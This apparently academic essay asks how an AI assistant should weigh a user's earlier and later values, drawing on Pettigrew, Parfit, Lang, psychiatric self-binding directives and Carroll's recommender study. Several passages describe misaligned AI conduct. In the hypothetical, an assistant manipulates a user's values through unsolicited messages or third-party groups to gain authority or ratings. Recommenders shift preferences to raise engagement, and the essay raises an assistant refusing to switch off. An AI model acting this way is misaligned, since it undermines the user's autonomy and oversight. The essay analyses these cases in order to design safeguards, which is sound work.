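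In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska disputes Dworkin's premises that patients with dementia can no longer form critical interests and have lost the capacity for autonomy. In The Justice's summary, she thinks autonomy requires the ability to value, meaning to care about something in a sustained and meaningful way, but not a grasp of one's life as a whole. A man who can't say what year it is may still care, every day, that his grandchildren are treated kindly. On Jaworska's view, this gives him authority now, however little he resembles the man he was. If he can't work out how to act on what he values, he needs someone to help him do it, not overrule him.

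On Jaworska's view, the soothed Alice clearly keeps her authority, because she values comfort, can explain why and can plan her week around it. Dworkin's argument doesn't count against her either. He set aside Margo's present wishes because she could no longer form critical interests, and Alice has just formed some. So even the best-known defence of the earlier self in this debate gives an AI no reason to overrule someone who has merely changed.

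### Weighing the selves

So far one self or the other has had the last word. Pettigrew's weighted average, applied earlier to Bob's two selves, can take account of them all. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group whose members are that person's past, present and future selves. When she has to choose, she uses her present beliefs about the world, since they should already include whatever her earlier selves learned. But she averages the selves' values:

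$$U(a) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, U_i(a), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

Here $U_i(a)$ is the score that self $i$ gives to the outcome of action $a$, and $\alpha_i$ is that self's weight.

Suppose that keeping a directive is worth 10 to the earlier self and 0 to the later one, while dropping it is worth 2 to the earlier self and 8 to the later one. Let $w$ be the earlier self's weight, so that the later self's is $1-w$. Keeping the directive scores $10w$, and dropping it scores $2w + 8(1-w) = 8 - 6w$. Keeping wins only if

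$$10w > 8 - 6w, \quad \text{that is, if } w > 0.5.$$

With fixed weights, a self can get its way by caring more intensely, as influenced Bob did under equal weights. Pettigrew prevents this by giving a self less weight the further its values are from those of the self who is deciding. In his example, Fernando can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that once retired he will want to leave the money to his children. The more strongly the retired Fernando objects, the further his values are from the present Fernando's, so his objection gets less weight.

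The average can also depend on how finely someone describes the options. Pettigrew imagines deciding whether to adopt a child. At every time, he would score adopting at 2 and not adopting at 1. But his scores for raising an introvert and for raising an extrovert would shift as he learned which the child was. If he splits adoption into these two outcomes and weights his selves equally, the value of adopting falls from 2 to 0, and the average now favors not adopting. He recommends describing the options in enough detail to cover everything any of his selves would ever care about. That is hard for a person, and an assistant that chose the level of detail could affect the answer.

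### What could justify a weight

Pettigrew argues that nothing requires us to give a person's past, present and future selves equal weight, even though doing so looks neutral. His example is Aneri, who is choosing between the police and a job in conservation. All her selves would score conservation at 6. Her past and present selves score police work at 2, but the job would change her so that her future self scored it at 18. With equal weights, police work averages about 7.3 and wins, as it does whenever the future self's weight exceeds a quarter. Pettigrew finds this kind of result troubling because it can favour learning to like an oppressive society over reforming it. An AI that maximised an equally weighted average could similarly raise that average by changing people so that their future selves gave higher scores.

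Pettigrew doesn't think rationality fixes the weights. He says people may reasonably consider three kinds of connection between selves when setting them: shared memories and beliefs, shared values, and benefits that one self received from another's sacrifices.

The first two measure closeness to the self who is deciding. That makes sense for Fernando, who decides while he is still working. But if he faced the same choice on the day he retired, the same reasoning would give most weight to the self who wants to leave the money to his children. An assistant that has to weigh two Alices has no present self to measure from. Suppose the two are connected to degree 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the assistant measures from the earlier Alice, she has a weight of 1 and the later one 0.6, so the earlier one's share is $1/1.6 = 0.625$ and the assistant keeps the directive. If it measures from the later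 Alice, the earlier one's share is $0.6/1.6 = 0.375$, and it sets the directive aside. Whenever the degree is below 1, the Alice it measures from gets more than half the weight and so prevails in this example. Someone therefore has to choose which Alice to start from before the assistant can use connectedness to decide between them.

Sacrifice is a more independent reason to consider a past self's preferences. Pettigrew argues that a person owes those preferences some weight if her past selves gave something up and her present self has justly benefited. The early Alice went without food she loved, and the later Alice has a healthier heart. But for Pettigrew an act is a sacrifice only if it wasn't meant to secure something in return. If the early Alice ate well so that her later self would be free to do as she liked in good health, she made a sacrifice. If she did it so that her later self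 would keep to the diet, she made an investment, and the later Alice owes her nothing for it. Sacrifice is therefore a poor basis for enforcing a directive, because it gives weight only to an earlier self who wasn't trying to control the later one.

Pettigrew also allows that some obligations of this kind are real even though nobody should enforce them by coercion. When the later Alice decides whether to eat burgers, she may owe something to her earlier self, who went without them. It doesn't follow that her assistant may enforce that obligation by refusing to order one.

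Whether enforcement would wrong her depends partly on who has a claim to autonomy. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, points out that many theorists think people lose autonomy when someone removes an option they would have chosen. Binding a future self reduces that self's autonomy if autonomy belongs to each self, but it may be part of how a person directs her life if autonomy belongs to the whole person. He leaves the question open. *How should we treat our future selves?* comes closer to siding with the later self. It gives her a "right to an open present", a claim to pursue her own principles of action, and obliges the earlier self not to endanger the conditions the later self would need to pursue any principles at all.

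### Three rules for an AI

A designer could build one of these views into an assistant by setting a threshold of connectedness for keeping authority, by making authority proportional to connectedness, or by ignoring connectedness and giving authority to the living person.

Under a **threshold rule**, Alice keeps full authority until her connectedness to the Alice of the reference time falls below some level, and after that the assistant follows the earlier Alice's instructions. Parfit's figure of one half doesn't support a rule about authority over many years, because he used it to define a link between one day and the next. With the invented rate of loss above, Alice would have 478 of her 1,000 links left after seven years, so under a threshold of one half she would lose control of her assistant simply by growing older. A threshold of one tenth would postpone this to the twenty-second year.

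The designer could instead compare Alice each year with how she was the year before. She would then have 900 links each time and never lose authority. But an assistant that changed her just as gradually would never trigger the rule either, and detecting such slow influence might have been the reason for the rule.

The threshold also gives the assistant a reason to change Alice. An assistant that maximises her original scores loses 20 points a week to the burgers she orders when relaxed. If it pushed her below the threshold, it could ignore her orders and win those points back. It could do this without changing her mind about food, because memories, plans and habits all count as links. For example, it could encourage her to drop old friends, give up the piano and stop looking at old photographs.

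**Authority in proportion to connectedness.** This rule gives the later Alice a weight of $c$, her connectedness to her earlier self, and the earlier Alice a weight of $1-c$. It agrees with Beck's point that the older Russian keeps some power to release his wife. It also counts how much each self cares. With $c = 0.6$ and the scores in the directive example, dropping the directive wins 5.6 to 4. If dropping it were worth only 3 to the later Alice, keeping it would win 4 to 2.6.

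However, an assistant can't obey 60 per cent of an order to switch itself off, so a yes-or-no decision still has a tipping point, which is $c = 0.5$ in the directive example. The incentive to change Alice is also spread more widely than under a threshold, because an assistant committed to the earlier Alice's directive gains a little influence over the outcome with every link it weakens, starting on the first day.

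Under both rules, the authority that the later Alice loses passes in name to the earlier Alice. But the earlier Alice can't clarify what she meant or change her mind. The assistant has to interpret her, so in practice it gains the authority.

A designer might try to remove this reward with a rule that no change the AI caused can reduce Alice's authority. This rule differs from one based on the narrow version of psychological continuity that Parfit describes. In that version, a person's character can change radically and still be continuous if the causes are normal ones, such as age, experience or deliberate effort, but direct tampering with the brain breaks the continuity. If authority depended on this continuity, an assistant could deprive Alice of her authority by tampering with her. The designer's rule would remove the reward in principle, but somebody would have to find out which changes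 the AI caused.

**Authority for the living person.** The assistant obeys Alice as she is now, however much she has changed. It gains no authority by changing her, and nobody has to measure how connected she is to her past self. An assistant rewarded for satisfying her orders could still gain by influencing her to give easier ones, but that problem comes from what it is rewarded for, and a different rule about authority wouldn't fix it.

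The drawback is that Margo's directive and the young Russian's instruction would have no force once the later person objected. Parfit's smoker shows that the rule needs an exception for clouded judgement, and Pettigrew's examples help to show how narrow that exception should be. Bill, a lifelong atheist, is dying and terrified, and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill's values probably haven't changed, and that fear has stopped them from guiding his choices. Brenda was also an atheist, but she found God on a trip to Rome, when she believed she had many years to live. A car accident then left her dying, and she too wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks people are much more inclined to let her have one than to let Bill. An assistant with an old instruction never to call a priest might have some reason to hesitate over Bill's request, but it should carry out Brenda's, even though she has changed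 more.

This exception depends on the person's present condition, not on how closely she resembles an earlier self. An assistant can't trigger it by giving Alice new tastes. The assistant could still gain by confusing her, or by reporting that she was confused, so someone else should judge whether she can make the decision. Outsiders can probably judge this more reliably than how much of the earlier Alice remains, because they can ask her for her reasons.

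With that exception, the third rule is the most defensible of the three. It doesn't commit the designer to an evolving target, because an assistant can obey Alice's orders without being rewarded for changing what she wants. The case for the rule is strongest when she orders the assistant to stop. If the assistant refuses to order her a burger, she can walk to the restaurant, but if it refuses to switch off, she may have no other way to get rid of it.

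## Revising a fixed baseline by approved procedures

Even if the living Alice can always give her assistant orders and switch it off, the assistant needs a target for everything she hasn't given an order about, such as what to buy and what to suggest for dinner. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining such a target and concluded that each either leads an AI to influence people in undesirable ways or makes it too cautious. A hybrid target is meant to avoid both faults. It starts from a fixed baseline and allows revisions only through procedures Alice approved in advance.

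Let $B_0$ be the values Alice records at the reference time, and $B_k$ the baseline after $k$ approved revisions. The assistant scores every step by $B_k$ until revision $k+1$ is approved. This is a renewed snapshot with a check before each renewal, so the assistant may still gain by causing or preventing a revision. The approval procedure doesn't remove these incentives, but it can make them harder to act on.

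### The parts of a procedure

The baseline should contain Alice's reasons as well as her verdicts, because otherwise nobody can later tell whether those reasons still hold. She also has to decide how tightly each part should bind her. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), which draws on experiments about choices over time, separates two reasons for putting less weight on the future. People who know they will face temptation do best to bind themselves, for example by keeping junk food out of the house, while those who know that the future is uncertain prefer to stay flexible. Alice might therefore bind herself tightly about late-night orders and loosely about how much her health should matter in ten years.

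Whoever proposes a revision can shape the outcome. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, addresses a similar problem in AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, memories and tools. The framework lets an agent generate changes but not control the tests used to decide whether to keep them. By the same principle, Alice's assistant could report that she overrode it on twelve evenings this month, but only she could propose a revision.

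Lonkar also sets a standard of evidence. The agent must finish a proposed change before anyone tests it, and the testers must use fresh data. The change must bring a meaningful improvement in at least one main objective, without an unacceptable loss in any protected ability. If the evidence is inconclusive, the old version stays.

A simulation shows why the testers can't simply trust their evaluator. In each of 3,000 runs, ten changes came up for approval, some beneficial and some harmful. The harmful changes lowered performance by 0.10, but in one condition the evaluator rated every change 0.25 too high, so the harmful ones appeared to raise performance by 0.15 and cleared the threshold of 0.05. A test that used the evaluator's scores uncorrected accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of the runs. A test that corrected for the evaluator's bias by comparing it with a trusted reference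 accepted none, but it needed many observations to accept the beneficial changes. With 5,000 observations for each comparison it accepted only 66 per cent of them, and with 20,000 it accepted all. Lonkar has not tried the framework on a real agent.

If the assistant has already made Alice more receptive to a change, she resembles the biased evaluator. Nobody can take 20,000 readings of her values or compare them with a trusted reference, so only the general principle applies to her. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) states this principle as a requirement that standards be testable independently of the rule being revised.

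For a person, the best substitute for an approved procedure may be evidence about what caused the change. Sharma and colleagues' rules for classifying conversations count a change as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result represents her own values. An AI can produce that feeling, which is a form of later approval. But the rules also exclude doubts and conflicts about values that come from elsewhere, such as therapy, a religious community or other people, and an outsider can at least partly check where a change came from.

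A waiting period gives a craving time to pass. It protects Alice less from an assistant that talks to her every day, because the assistant can keep influencing her during the wait. Waiting therefore helps only if the assistant avoids the subject in the meantime. Another drawback is that the assistant keeps acting on an older picture of Alice, as in the lag model with a low updating rate.

Some revisions will turn out badly, so the procedure should specify what Alice can undo. Lonkar's framework requires a limited trial of an accepted change before it becomes permanent, with someone authorised to stop it and the old version ready to restore. Restoring the old version can't unsend an email or reverse every payment. Changes in Alice herself are harder still to undo, because restoring her old baseline from a file doesn't make her hold those values again.

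The procedure also has to specify who approves revisions and how its own rules may change. People in psychiatry have experience deciding who may enforce an earlier instruction, and constitutional lawyers have experience with rules about changing the rules.

### Self-binding contracts in psychiatry

Some people with bipolar or psychotic disorders know that in a crisis they will refuse treatment they would otherwise want. A self-binding directive lets them consent in advance to compulsory admission or treatment. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after Homer's hero, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without following them. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a study of German stakeholders, the patient and a representative of the treatment team both sign the directive, and the patient can't revoke it in the circumstances it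 covers.

Someone then has to decide whether those circumstances have arisen. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* proposes enforcing a directive only if an assessment, informed by the directive itself, finds that the patient can no longer make decisions about treatment. But *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that such contracts usually aim to override the patient's resistance when the patient is probably still legally competent. Waiting for incapacity conflicts with that aim because a directive is most useful early in a crisis. The main concern in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* is how to be sure that someone's capacity is already impaired when doctors intervene early.

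Swiss law on advance directives gives more weight to the patient's current wishes. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* explains that doctors must follow a directive unless it breaks the law or they have reasonable doubts that it reflects the patient's free will or current wishes. Doctors who don't follow it must record why. Under a similar rule, an assistant would have something close to an evolving target, because any change in Alice's values casts doubt on whether the baseline reflects her current wishes.

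The Netherlands has allowed binding directives since 2008. Otherwise, according to Dwang in de Zorg's *What is the Compulsory Mental Healthcare Act?*, Dutch law permits compulsory care only if it is the only way to eliminate serious harm and is proportionate and effective. A directive can let doctors act before the harm becomes that serious. In *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven patients with directives, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. They thought that directives gave patients more say and could prevent harm, but they described several practical failures:

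- A crisis can develop within a couple of days, while legal authorisation takes much longer.
- One patient's directive allowed a bit of excitement, which the patient found hard to distinguish from the beginning of mania.
- Another patient's sister reported a relapse, but staff had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing wrong. Within a few weeks it was clear that the sister was right.
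- An outpatient team told a hospital ward about a woman's directive a week after her admission.
- Patients and professionals worried that nobody kept directives up to date, although one patient improved hers after each illness.

Very few patients complete a directive, and van Melle and colleagues warn that the people they interviewed probably favour directives more than most. But in an earlier survey of 932 people with bipolar disorder, 69 per cent wanted a self-binding clause. Van Melle and colleagues support a faster procedure, in which the psychiatrist and a person the patient trusts apply together, and a judge hears the patient and decides within 24 hours.

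The evidence on outcomes is encouraging but indirect. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* cites two meta-analyses in which advance directives and crisis plans reduced involuntary admissions by 25 and 23 per cent. The meta-analyses cover such documents in general, so they can't show how much of the benefit, if any, comes from binding the patient.

Alice's situation also differs from a psychiatric crisis. After a manic episode ends, the patient can say whether the directive helped and correct it. But a change in Alice's values may be permanent, so she may never return to her earlier values and judge the baseline by them.

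### Weakness or a change of mind

When Alice says that she cares less about her diet now, her assistant can't tell from her words alone whether she is giving in to temptation or her values have changed. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the Anchoring Problem. An advisor that "drops anchor" keeps the user's original values and may miss a genuine change, while one that "chases the horizon" adopts whatever values the user now professes and may indulge a passing weakness.

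Lang imagines an AI advisor with two models of its user, one of the person she is and one of the person she hopes to become. It gives advice meant to bring the first closer to the second. Suppose it advises a lapsed vegetarian to refuse a meat dish, and she replies that vegetarianism isn't one of her values. There are three possible explanations:

- The advisor's models were wrong.
- The models were right, but she has changed.
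- The models are still right, but she denies it, through weakness of will or because she doesn't know herself well.

If she says she never held the value, the models are probably wrong, and if she says she no longer holds it, she has probably changed. But someone making excuses could make either claim.

Lang describes weakness of will using Agnes Callard's account, in which a person has a dominant outlook that she endorses on reflection and a subordinate one that still moves her. The advisor should support the dominant outlook by default but not unconditionally, because a subordinate outlook can be the beginning of a new value. Huckleberry Finn believes it is wrong to lie to protect Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but does so anyway, and few readers think he should have followed his reflective judgement.

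Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which the advisor asks the user what she used to believe, what she felt when it gave its advice, and what has changed. Both the advisor and the user have to give reasons. She has to show that her values have changed, but not that the new value is better. The more abrupt, significant and poorly explained the change, the more she has to show. Feeling that she has betrayed herself suggests weakness, while feeling estranged from her old ideal suggests a real change, though neither sign is conclusive. If the conversation doesn't settle the matter, the advisor leaves its models as they are.

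This is a sensible way for a friend to respond, and it doesn't require the assistant to overrule anybody. But if the case isn't resolved, the assistant keeps the old target, even for someone who has changed and can't explain why. Lang accepts that people sometimes can't find the answer by introspection. The method suits articulate users best, and Lang leaves open how to adapt it for people with little insight into themselves or little capacity for long discussions.

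### When the assistant is the better reasoner

Lang wants the advisor to be competent in every area of philosophy, which would make it a stronger debater than nearly all its users. The outcome of a discussion between such unequal partners may reflect only who argues better.

Suppose that half of Alice's requests to revise her baseline reflect real changes in her values and half reflect weakness. Suppose also that after discussing them with an equal, she keeps 80 per cent of the requests that reflect real changes and 20 per cent of those that reflect weakness. A request she keeps is then four times as likely to reflect a real change as weakness. Now suppose that she instead discusses them with an assistant that can talk her into either answer and scores higher if the revision passes. She keeps every request, so each is still equally likely to reflect a real change or weakness. If the assistant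 scores higher when the baseline stays, she drops every request, including those that reflect real changes.

Lang calls a version of this danger the Interference Problem. People tend to trust machines too much, so a user may believe what an advisor tells her about herself and then grow to fit the description. He replies that advertisers, friends and families already influence people's values, and that users could choose how forcefully their advisor argues, with restraint as the default. These points don't answer the worry about a much stronger reasoner. Alice can discount what an advertiser tells her because she knows what he wants, but she would find it harder to discount an argument she can't fault. Lang also expects the advisor to explain its doubts truthfully, which helps only if Alice can tell a good explanation from a bad one.

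A second AI could argue the other side, but Alice might be unable to judge between them, and two similarly trained systems could share a bias. It would be safer for the assistant to still ask Lang's questions but not argue or make the decision. It could ask Alice what had changed and record her answers, and somebody else could decide whether the answers were good enough.

### Rules for changing the rules

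As Hein explains in *Constitutional Entrenchment Clauses as Measures of Militant Democracy*, most modern constitutions are harder to amend than ordinary laws, and many have clauses that make certain provisions even harder to amend or forbid amending them at all. Germany's constitution, for example, requires two-thirds majorities in both chambers for an amendment, and no majority can abolish its commitment to human dignity.

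The written rule may matter less than people expect. *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014) finds that a country's amendment culture predicts constitutional change better than its amendment rule does, though other researchers have found that strict rules make amendments rarer. If Alice's procedure works the same way, requiring two signatures will do little to protect her when both people sign out of habit.

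An amendment rule also has to apply to changes to the rule itself. If a simple majority can repeal a two-thirds requirement, it can then change anything else. Similarly, a rule that Alice needs her sister's consent to revise her baseline does nothing if Alice, or an assistant that has influenced her, can delete the rule first.

Whoever enforces the limits gains power. In 2019, Slovakia's Constitutional Court struck down a constitutional amendment even though the constitution doesn't explicitly make any provision unamendable. Hein studied 153 decisions by European courts on constitutional amendments to ask whether such review protects democracy or endangers people's right to govern themselves. Someone who approves Alice's revisions could likewise protect her or take over part of her life.

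Lang doubts that users should be able to revise the method for accepting revisions. He argues that if the advisor approved a new method using the old one, it would give up the authority behind its own approval. But a parliament can replace its voting rule, and the vote is valid because the old rule was in force at the time. A more practical worry is that the advisor could use a sound method to approve a worse one, and then no longer have the sound method to correct the mistake.

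### Ten small revisions

Suppose Alice's values lie on a line, starting at 0, and she would always accept a change of up to 0.3 from her current position. Her baseline is then revised ten times, each time by 0.1 in the same direction. Each revision follows the rules and involves no lie, and Alice readily approves it just before it is made. The baseline ends at 1.0, although at the start she would have accepted nothing beyond 0.3.

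Medical researchers call a similar problem biocreep. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than the current one by more than a set margin. A treatment that passes may become the comparison for the next trial, so small losses can add up. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates this with four successive treatments that are 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent less effective than the original. In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, Gladstone and Vach (2014) examined 174 trials, assuming that 69 per cent of new treatments entering such trials are truly worse than the standard. On that assumption, a treatment that passed the median trial still had a 56 per cent chance of being worse. This suggests that the margins screen out few small losses, though the calculation doesn't show how far losses accumulate.

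*A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margins partly on the original trials against placebo. For Alice, this would mean measuring every revision against both $B_0$ and the previous version.

Measuring the total doesn't limit it, as Lonkar's mathematics shows. Let $Q(A)$ be the performance of version $A$ on a protected ability. Let $\rho_k$ be the loss allowed when a new reference version replaces reference $k$, and $\epsilon$ the loss allowed between the current reference, number $K$, and the version in use. Adding the comparisons gives

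$$Q(A) - Q(A^{(0)}) \ge -\left(\epsilon + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \rho_k\right).$$

If each replacement is allowed a loss of 0.1, the total loss after ten replacements can still reach 1.0, plus $\epsilon$. To stop the drift, a designer also has to cap the total loss.

The cap could apply to the sum of all revisions or to the net distance from the baseline. If Alice moves 0.1 away, then back, then away again, a cap of 0.3 on the sum allows her no further changes, although she is only 0.1 from where she started. A cap on net distance would allow more changes, but in the drift example both caps would block the fourth revision, however good her reasons. The student who gave up money for prisoners' rights would exceed any cap based on what she would have accepted on her first day.

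Periodic review, say after every fifth revision, makes Alice consider the whole change at once. The result depends on whose standard the reviewer applies. If it is the first Alice's, 0.5 is too far and the baseline goes back to 0.3, though the later Alice may have lived with the new one for years. By the later Alice's standard, 0.5 is right, so the drift continues.

Unlike a cap, an outside approver can consider reasons. But if Alice's sister compares each revision only with the one before it, she will pass all ten. If she compares each with the original, she will have her own limit, which Alice can't exceed.

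| Remedy | Where the baseline ends | Lock-in that returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | None |
| Cap of 0.3 on net distance | 0.3 | Blocks good changes beyond 0.3 |
| Review after every fifth revision, by the first Alice's standard | 0.3, after reaching 0.5 | Also reverses changes she has lived with |
| Review after every fifth revision, by the present Alice's standard | 1.0 | Little |
| Outside approver who would accept 0.6 | 0.6 | Holds her to the approver's limit |

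A soft cap is probably the best compromise. Alice could move the baseline by up to 0.3 through the ordinary procedure, and further with her sister's consent and a longer wait. Her sister would then have a veto over large changes, so Alice should also be free to end the arrangement and record a new baseline. She could do this even if she had been manipulated, but without that option her sister could hold her to her old values for life.

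### A complete procedure for Alice

Suppose that Alice's baseline gives her health a weight of 0.8 and company at meals a weight of 0.2. A healthy dinner at home scores 6 for health and 0 for company, while a burger with friends scores 0 and 10. The dinner at home therefore starts with a total of 4.8, and the burger with 2.0. Alice and her sister agree on these terms:

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The weights, Alice's reasons for them, and a note that she trusts her doctor and distrusts cravings and praise |
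| Proposals | Only Alice may propose a revision. Each month the assistant reports how often she overrode it |
| Evidence | Alice explains what has changed and gives at least one reason that didn't come from the assistant |
| Limits on the assistant | It asks set questions and offers no arguments. It doesn't raise the subject while a proposal is open, and its training doesn't reward either outcome |
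| Waiting | 30 days, with Alice confirming her request on three separate mornings, or 90 days if the total change from the original exceeds 0.3 |
| Approval | Up to 0.3, Alice decides and her sister checks that she has followed the rules. Beyond that, her sister must also agree. Her sister doesn't use the assistant, and she receives the full log of what it told Alice about food |
| Undoing | For three months Alice can go back without giving a reason, and the assistant makes no commitments that she couldn't cancel |
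| Changing the rules | Requires 90 days and her sister's consent. The old rules apply until then, and Alice can't revise her values for six months afterwards |

News from Alice's doctor takes effect at once because it changes her beliefs, not her values. Her order for tonight's dinner doesn't revise the baseline either. The assistant reminds her of the baseline once, waits twenty minutes and then orders whatever she wants. This gives her original request some force without letting the assistant overrule her. If she tells the assistant to stop or to end the arrangement, it does so immediately.

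Eighteen months later, one of Alice's friends dies, and the others begin to meet every Sunday. Alice realises that she has been turning down invitations to protect her diet, and she proposes lowering the weight on health to 0.6. This is 0.2 from the original, so the ordinary procedure applies. She says she no longer wants what she wanted before and can explain why. The log shows that the assistant had been sending her recipes and had said nothing about relaxing the diet. She confirms her request on three mornings, and her sister finds that she has followed the rules. A burger with friends now scores 4.0 and a healthy dinner at home 3.6, so the assistant starts accepting the Sunday invitations, but it still cooks on evenings when she eats alone.

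A year later, the developer begins training the assistant partly on users' ratings, and it learns that Alice rates it more highly when she feels relaxed about food. It praises her discipline and passes on true stories about people who gave up dieting and felt better. After four months she proposes a weight of 0.3. That is only 0.3 below the current baseline but 0.5 below the original, so she needs her sister's consent and has to wait 90 days. The log contains 41 messages in favour of relaxing the diet, none of which she had asked for. Both of her reasons come from those messages, so the proposal fails for lack of evidence. Her sister records it as unproven, not as wrong, and Alice may try again. Her case will be stronger if she still wants the change after three months without such messages and has found reasons of her own.

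A subtler assistant could have got further by mentioning an online group of cheerful former dieters and letting the members supply the reasons. If Alice had then asked for 0.5, the change would have been exactly 0.3 from the original, and her reason would have seemed to come from elsewhere. Her sister would only have had to check that the change followed the rules, and would probably have let it through. The next step, to 0.4, would have required her sister's consent. The procedure limits how far hidden manipulation can move the baseline before another person has to agree. It can't reliably detect the manipulation, because the log records only what the assistant told Alice and can't show what she would have come to value without it.

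## Measuring whether an AI has changed its user's values

Suppose that Alice rated the importance of her health at 80 out of 100 when she installed the assistant, and rates it at 60 a year later. The drop of 20 points doesn't show what the assistant did, because her values would have changed somewhat anyway. What matters is the difference between her rating now and the rating she would have given now without the assistant:

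$$\Delta = \theta_{\text{with}}(t) - \theta_{\text{without}}(t).$$

The second term comes from the inaction baseline. If Alice would have drifted to 68 without the assistant, the assistant's effect is −8. Nobody can observe both terms, because she lives through the year only once. Researchers have to estimate the missing one from other people, another period of her life, or a model of her.

Even the first term is hard to measure. Kanwal and Tran point out that people often form their preferences when someone asks about them. For example, they favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than its mortality rate, though the two describe the same odds. Asking can also change the answer, so a monthly questionnaire about health might make Alice care about it more. Asking a comparison group the same questions deals with most of this, but it doesn't help if the assistant changes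 how its users understand the questions. If the assistant has soothed Alice, she might still call her health very important but mean only that she wants to stay out of hospital.

### Four ways to estimate the missing year

The most reliable method is to decide by lottery who gets the assistant. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average, so the assistant probably caused any later difference between them. If the average rating falls from 80 to 60 among those with the assistant and to 68 among those without, the average effect is −8. This average doesn't show the effect on Alice herself. It will also understate the size of the effect if people without the assistant use a rival product or pick up new attitudes from friends who have the assistant.

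A second method is to take the AI away from people who already use it. Kanwal and Tran describe a randomised trial of this kind before the 2018 US election, in which people who lost access to Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. This method detects only effects that depend on continued use. If Alice's group rises from 60 to 62 after a month without the assistant, while people who kept it stay at 60, the trial detects 2 of the 8 points. It misses the other 6 because they persist without the assistant, and lasting changes matter most for value lock-in.

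Only simulation can run two copies of the same user through a year, one with the assistant and one without, and then measure the difference between their values. The result is only as good as the rules that determine how the simulated user changes.

Researchers can also compare the assistant's users with similar people who chose not to use it. Matching the two groups on age, health and starting values helps, but people who install a soothing assistant may already have been losing interest in their health. If the matched non-users fell only to 74, researchers would attribute 14 points of the users' decline to the assistant, 6 more than it caused.

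| Method | Estimated effect in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised access | −8 | The comparison group may be exposed indirectly |
| Withdrawal for a month | −2 | Misses changes that last |
| Simulated users | Depends on the model | Repeats the model's assumptions |
| Panel of similar people | −14 | Users and non-users may already have been changing differently |

A developer could also randomly assign users to one of two versions of an assistant, which denies nobody access. Facebook once altered what 689,003 people saw in their feeds and shifted the emotions they expressed. Comparing two versions can't detect an effect that both share.

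### The 2022 recommender study

Developers would prefer to know how a system will change people before they release it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to predict this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented a user's preferences at step $t$ as a list of numbers, $u_t$, and each item of content as another list, $x_t$. The user's engagement with the item is the product $u_t^\top x_t$, which is high when the two lists match.

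A recommender can record what users choose, but not what they prefer. Carroll and colleagues linked the two by assuming that people are more likely to choose items that engage them more. They then trained a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders had shown and what users had chosen. At each step, the network estimates the user's preferences, and the assumed rule converts that estimate into a predicted choice. Training adjusts the network to make these predictions more accurate. To test a new recommender, the developer has it pick items for a simulated user, samples a choice from the predictions, adds that choice to the user's history and repeats the process.

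The next problem was to decide which shifts to worry about. Carroll and colleagues didn't try to define a bad shift. They named two "safe" courses that a user's preferences could take, and treated large departures from them as suspect. In one, preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, they develop as they would under a recommender that shows items at random, which stands in for having no recommender at all. The distance from a safe course is

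$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_t^\top x_t - (u_t^{\text{safe}})^\top x_t\,\right].$$

The measure is large when users enjoy items they would not have enjoyed if their preferences had followed the safe course. To penalise such shifts, the researchers trained recommenders on the sum of three scores for the same items, based on the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had if shown random recommendations.

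They tested this on simulated users who chose more predictably, and so engaged more, once their preferences had moved to certain regions. The table gives each recommender's total scores, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-recommender preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
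| One step ahead, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement by shifting users' preferences so that they liked its content. That content had slightly negative value by their original preferences. With the penalty, it kept users' preferences much closer to both safe courses but lost about 30 per cent of its engagement, a loss the paper calls slight.

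Those scores use the simulated users' true preferences, which no real developer would have. When the researchers used their learned model instead, it still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one. But it overestimated the unpenalised long-term recommender's sum as 8.91, when the true figure was 6.33, and that is the system a developer would most need to catch.

Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting where manipulation would be rewarded, and that real people's preferences probably change in more complicated ways. Their "natural" course of preferences also involves influence, since random items changed the simulated users' preferences too. In their model, a preference is whatever best explains a user's next click, which may have little to do with the user's values.

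Later work has developed the objective more than the measurement. The DR-MDP paper generalised the natural course into an objective called natural shifts reward and described its drawbacks, while experiments on manipulation learned through training moved from recommenders to chatbots. In 2026, Kanwal and Tran still listed learning how preferences evolve and measuring an AI's influence on them as future research.

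### What experiments on people have measured

Experiments on people don't need a simulated user, but most measure factual beliefs or opinions on a particular question. Either can change while a person's values stay the same.

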